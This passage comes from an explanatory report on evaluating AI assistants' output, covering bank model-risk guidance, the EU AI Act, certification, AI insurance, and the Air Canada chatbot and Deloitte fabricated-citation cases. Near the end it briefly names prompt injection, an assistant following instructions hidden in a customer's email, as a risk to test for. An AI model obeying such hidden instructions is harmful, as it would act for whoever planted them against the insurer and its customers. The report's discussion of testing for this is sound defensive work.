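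This may be why most of the companies in Cleanlab's survey relied on evaluation methods they built themselves. Cleanlab thinks the companies want control and transparency, but warns that such methods often lack real-time coverage. An insurer, for example, could sensibly buy the software that stores traces and runs tests, and write its own rubric.

It is harder to say how much the products reduce errors. Ge and colleagues found that controlled experiments were common in research on building agents, but that evidence from long-term real-world use was more limited. None of the four vendors' reports compares error rates at companies with and without such tools.

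The insurer can at least test a product's judge before buying it. The test needs 50 letters from real claims that its handlers have already failed and 200 that they have passed. If the judge fails 40 of the 50 bad letters, its true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If it also fails 60 of the 200 good ones, handlers would have to read thousands of good letters a month, and the insurer can work out what that would cost.

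## What evidence do regulators, insurers and courts ask for?

Suppose the insurer's project team finds 8 errors in 400 letters and concludes that handlers can stop reviewing them. The team built the assistant, wrote the rubric and will look good if the project succeeds, so other people may want an independent check. A checker from outside the team could regrade 100 of the 392 letters the team passed in about 8 hours. If 3 of the 100 are wrong, there are probably about 12 errors among the 392. The error rate would then be about 5% instead of 2%, and review saves time above 4.6%. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a good reason not to act on the team's result yet.

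Banks employ validators to do this kind of checking. Regulators, insurance underwriters, business customers and courts may also need convincing, but few of them ask for an error rate.

### How US banks validate their models

The standard text for US banks was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It extended the OCC's 2000 guidance on validating models to cover how banks develop, use and govern them. A "model" here is a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as the chance that a borrower will default.

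The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model and have the authority to get it changed. Validators generally shouldn't be people who built the model, use it or have a stake in its approval. The regulators warned against relying on users' complaints, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The insurer could easily have this problem, since its managers have more reason to investigate overpayments than wrongly refused claims.

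Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts:

- conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, and whether small changes in the input cause unexpectedly large changes in the output
- ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change, and how often staff override it
- outcomes analysis: whether the output matches what later happened

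For example, if a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank expects about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. If there were 260 defaults, validators would look for the cause, which could be a fault in the model or a recession that affected many borrowers at once.

The regulators also told banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the bank had fixed them.

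### Where these requirements fit badly

Suppose a bank uses an assistant like the insurer's to answer customers who dispute a card payment. The assistant's letters aren't quantitative estimates, so it was arguable whether SR 11-7 covered it. But the regulators said that qualitative methods outside their definition of a model also needed rigorous controls.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest part to apply. Borrowers either repay or don't, so the bank eventually learns how good its default estimates were. Most letters have no such outcome, so the bank needs experts to grade a sample.

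Conceptual soundness is also difficult to assess, because the bank normally can't inspect the training data or internal workings of a model it rents. It can examine the parts it controls, such as the prompt, the document search and the rules for when a person takes over.

Testing an AI application with small changes to its input works if the bank decides which parts of the output should stay the same. For example, validators can reword a customer's email in five ways and check whether the bank's decision or the refund changes. They can ignore differences in the wording of the letter, which will vary anyway.

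An annual review is too slow for an application that changes every week. If validation takes six weeks and developers change the prompt every two, they will have replaced the version under review before validators finish. The bank could have validators approve a test set and a threshold in advance, let developers rerun the test after small changes, and save full validation for a new model or a new tool. It could still miss a change if the supplier updated its model without notice.

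Other requirements apply to the assistant with little change. SR 11-7 treats frequent overrides as a sign that a model needs revision. The bank can similarly count how often staff correct the assistant's drafts, though that count leaves out the errors they miss.

### What has replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but makes them much more flexible. It drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model and its use. The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the work is, rather than on where validators sit in the organisation. Banks can also do less for models that have little effect on their business.

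The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied the old version to every bank the Fed supervised, with allowance for size. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

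Bank regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says this is because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of them. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), that request was still only planned in July. In the meantime, banks had to choose their own controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

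By June, bank supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave them a set of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

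On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that does cover generative AI and agents. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The framework ranks uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank hands over and how closely people supervise the system, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the insurer's claims-paying agent would need stricter controls than its letter-drafting assistant.

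Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components. Several resemble good evaluation practice. A bank may record what an agent is allowed to do, reassess it after material changes, and monitor both its average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It may also adapt validation to systems whose output varies or whose supplier keeps updating them. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework also doesn't specify how many letters a bank should grade or what error rate is acceptable.

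### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but the strictest apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. A system that handles letters about stolen bicycles and storm damage would probably not count as high-risk.

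A company that uses a high-risk system, called a "deployer", must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to trained, competent people with real authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if the system presents a serious risk. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. These private deployers include lenders that score individuals' credit and companies that price life or health insurance.

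The Act puts most of the responsibility for accuracy on the "provider", the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. The provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no number, and state that level in the instructions. An insurer that built a high-risk system for its own use would be both provider and deployer, so it would need to both produce the accuracy figure and supervise the system.

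None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but those that named unclear legal consequences as a barrier must also wait longer to see how authorities apply the rules.

### Guidance on measurement and certificates for management

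NIST's recent documents, including the draft TEVV-Athlon method, are closer to a measurement manual, and they are voluntary. Draft guidance from January 2026 covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. A February report distinguishes accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A validator reviewing the insurer's 8 errors in 400 letters should therefore look at the upper limit of 3.9% for the error rate across all letters, not the 2% rate in the sample.

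To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an outside auditor checks whether the company has a working system for managing AI. The company needs a policy, people with defined responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects, internal audits, and a process for correcting problems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a product, so the insurer could hold a certificate while 10% of its letters were wrong, provided it followed a sound process for assessing and dealing with the errors.

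Such a certificate still has some value to a business customer as evidence that somebody investigates complaints and keeps records, but it can't replace a test on the customer's own cases.

### Insurance for AI errors

Companies can insure against some of the harm their AI causes, but ordinary liability policies may not cover it. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth was from a low base, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

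Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, whose policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. A letter that costs a customer money would more often fall under professional liability. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for that type of policy, which can apply to any use of AI.

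Underwriters have reason to worry about correlated errors as well as the average error rate. Different employees tend to make different mistakes, but one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of wrong letters at many companies in the same week. An underwriter that had insured all those companies would have to pay all their claims at once.

Other insurers sell dedicated AI policies and want to examine the system first. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. There is no test that every underwriter accepts.

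A company needs good measurements to claim on this kind of policy as well as to buy it. Suppose a policy pays if more than 5% of letters are wrong. If handlers grade 100 letters and find 8 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%, and the underwriter can reasonably say that the rate may still be under 5%. If they grade 400 letters and find 32 errors, the estimate is still 8%, but the lower limit is above 5%. The two sides should agree on the sample size, the definition of an error and who does the grading before they sign.

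### Who pays for unchecked output?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024, a British Columbia small claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

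Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and noted that the airline had provided no information about the kind of chatbot it was.

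The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A record of tests on questions about bereavement fares might have helped Air Canada argue that it had been careful. Such a record would be less useful to the insurer in a dispute over a wrong refusal, because if the policy covers the loss, the insurer owes the money however carefully it tested the letter.

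In the second case, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the firm agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

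Errors like these are quick to find. If a report has 140 references and each takes five minutes to look up, one person can check them all in under 12 hours. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. To avoid this, a client could require the adviser to disclose its use of AI and supply a record of who checked each source.

### Would outside standards speed adoption?

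Many in the banking industry think clearer rules would help. CBA (2025), the lobby group for US consumer banks, told the White House's science office that the government should encourage AI adoption by clarifying how guidance on models applies to it. This is plausible, because a manager who doesn't know what an examiner will want may keep human review indefinitely or not release the application, even if its test results are good.

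But the same letter asked for a more "innovation-centric" approach, so the group wanted lighter rules as well as clearer ones. If adoption rose after the rules became both lighter and clearer, it would be hard to tell which change had caused it. The April revision does little to answer this, because it relaxed the rules for traditional models and left generative AI out.

Critics say outside standards mostly produce paperwork. The agencies had some sympathy with this view: OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of its work to "reduce unnecessary burden". A bank can have a complete inventory, a named owner for every application and a signed risk assessment without anyone having graded a letter. Smaller companies also find such work harder to afford, since much of it costs the same however many letters an application writes.

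This criticism is strong against certificates that buyers mistake for proof of accuracy, but weaker against an independent check of actual output, such as the regrading of 100 letters, which took a day and could have changed the insurer's decision. However, an outside checker that depends on the insurer for its next contract may be no tougher than the insurer's own staff.

Shared standards could also reduce some repeated work. If 50 insurers buy the same assistant and each grades 400 letters, they spend about 1,650 hours between them. One testing firm could check some risks for all of them, such as whether the assistant follows instructions hidden in a customer's email. The letters are harder to test centrally because each insurer has its own policies and documents. The insurers could more safely share rules for drawing the sample, choosing independent graders and reporting the uncertainty,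 and each apply them to its own letters.
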